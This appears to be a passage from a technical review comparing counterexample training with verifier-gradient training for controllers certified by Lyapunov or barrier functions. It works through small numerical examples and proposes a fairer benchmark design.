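The verifier runs only when the searches that need less compute find nothing, whereas Wang and colleagues solve a certificate program at every update. Interval arithmetic cannot prove the conditions right next to the target, where both V and its rate of change approach zero, so Hu and colleagues use an SDP there. That part of the proof needs an upper bound on the second derivatives of the dynamics near the target. Hu and colleagues use the largest value found at densely sampled points, which can be too low, so a rigorous proof would need a guaranteed upper bound.

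Counterexample training often gives the policy the same gradient as differentiating a verifier would. Suppose the verifier returns the largest violation over all states for a fixed certificate. By the envelope rule, the derivative of this largest violation with respect to θ equals the derivative of the violation at the worst state, with that state held fixed. In the scalar system with B = x² − 2, λ = 0 and θ = 0.5, the worst state is |x| = 3. The violation there, 2(1 − θ)x², has slope −18 in θ, and so does the largest violation. The two gradients can differ when the violation has a corner at the worst state, as in the earlier ReLU example, or when the search finds a violating state that isn't the worst one.

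An LP or SDP verifier also finds the best certificate for the current policy before it measures the violation. With λ = −1, the policy θ = 1.3 violates the rate-of-change condition for B = x² − 2 by 1.6 at |x| = 3, and training on that state increases θ. A solver that optimises B can find B = x² − 3.6, which certifies the policy without changing it. Counterexample training adjusts the certificate too, but by gradient steps, so in the meantime the policy may change to remove violations that a better certificate would have removed without lowering the return.

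It is an open question whether this advantage justifies solving an optimisation problem at every update, because none of the comparisons above trains the same policy both ways. The closest evidence comes from the mixed-integer experiments of Dai and colleagues, which used neural networks and a different verifier. Counterexample training was much faster on a pendulum, but only training with the verifier gradient produced a result for the twelve-state quadrotor.

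### The missing experiment

The certificate gradient seems most likely to outperform other methods on larger systems. The pendulum tests had two, four and six state variables, and a grid needs far more points as that number grows. Suppose that dV/dt changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and that the condition holds at every grid point with 0.02 to spare. It then holds everywhere if no state is more than 0.02 from a grid point. Covering a square with sides of length 2 this closely takes about 5,000 points, but covering the six-dimensional equivalent takes about 3.5 trillion.

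Training does not need such a fine grid, since the final check supplies the proof, but a coarse grid may miss violations. Random samples may miss them too. If violations fill a millionth of the region, 10,000 random samples have a 99 per cent chance of missing them all. A search that moves towards larger violations can still find them, so a strong sampled baseline for a large system should include such a search.

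Each method should also get the same total computing time, including failed attempts and the final check. In the one-pendulum test, the sampled loss took about half as long as the certificate gradient. The time left over could have been used for more samples, longer training or a second run with a different seed. More runs would also make the results easier to interpret. Success rates of 100 and 60 per cent could easily be luck with five runs per method, but would arise by chance only about 4 per cent of the time with ten.

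A comparison should measure the return each method achieves at a required margin. The pendulum tables list margins and training times, but a controller can often gain margin by performing worse, and an engineer who needs a margin of 0.002 does not benefit from 0.0036 if the controller wastes energy to reach it. The final verifier should also be stronger than the one in the training loop, because the DSOS results suggest that part of the gradient's advantage comes from fitting the policy to one particular check.

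Finally, the experiment should include a mixed schedule, which trains on samples or counterexamples first and uses the certificate gradient only near the end. In the pendulum tests, such a schedule kept the full margin. It took less than half the time for one and two pendulums but saved almost no time for three. It may still be a stronger option than either method alone.
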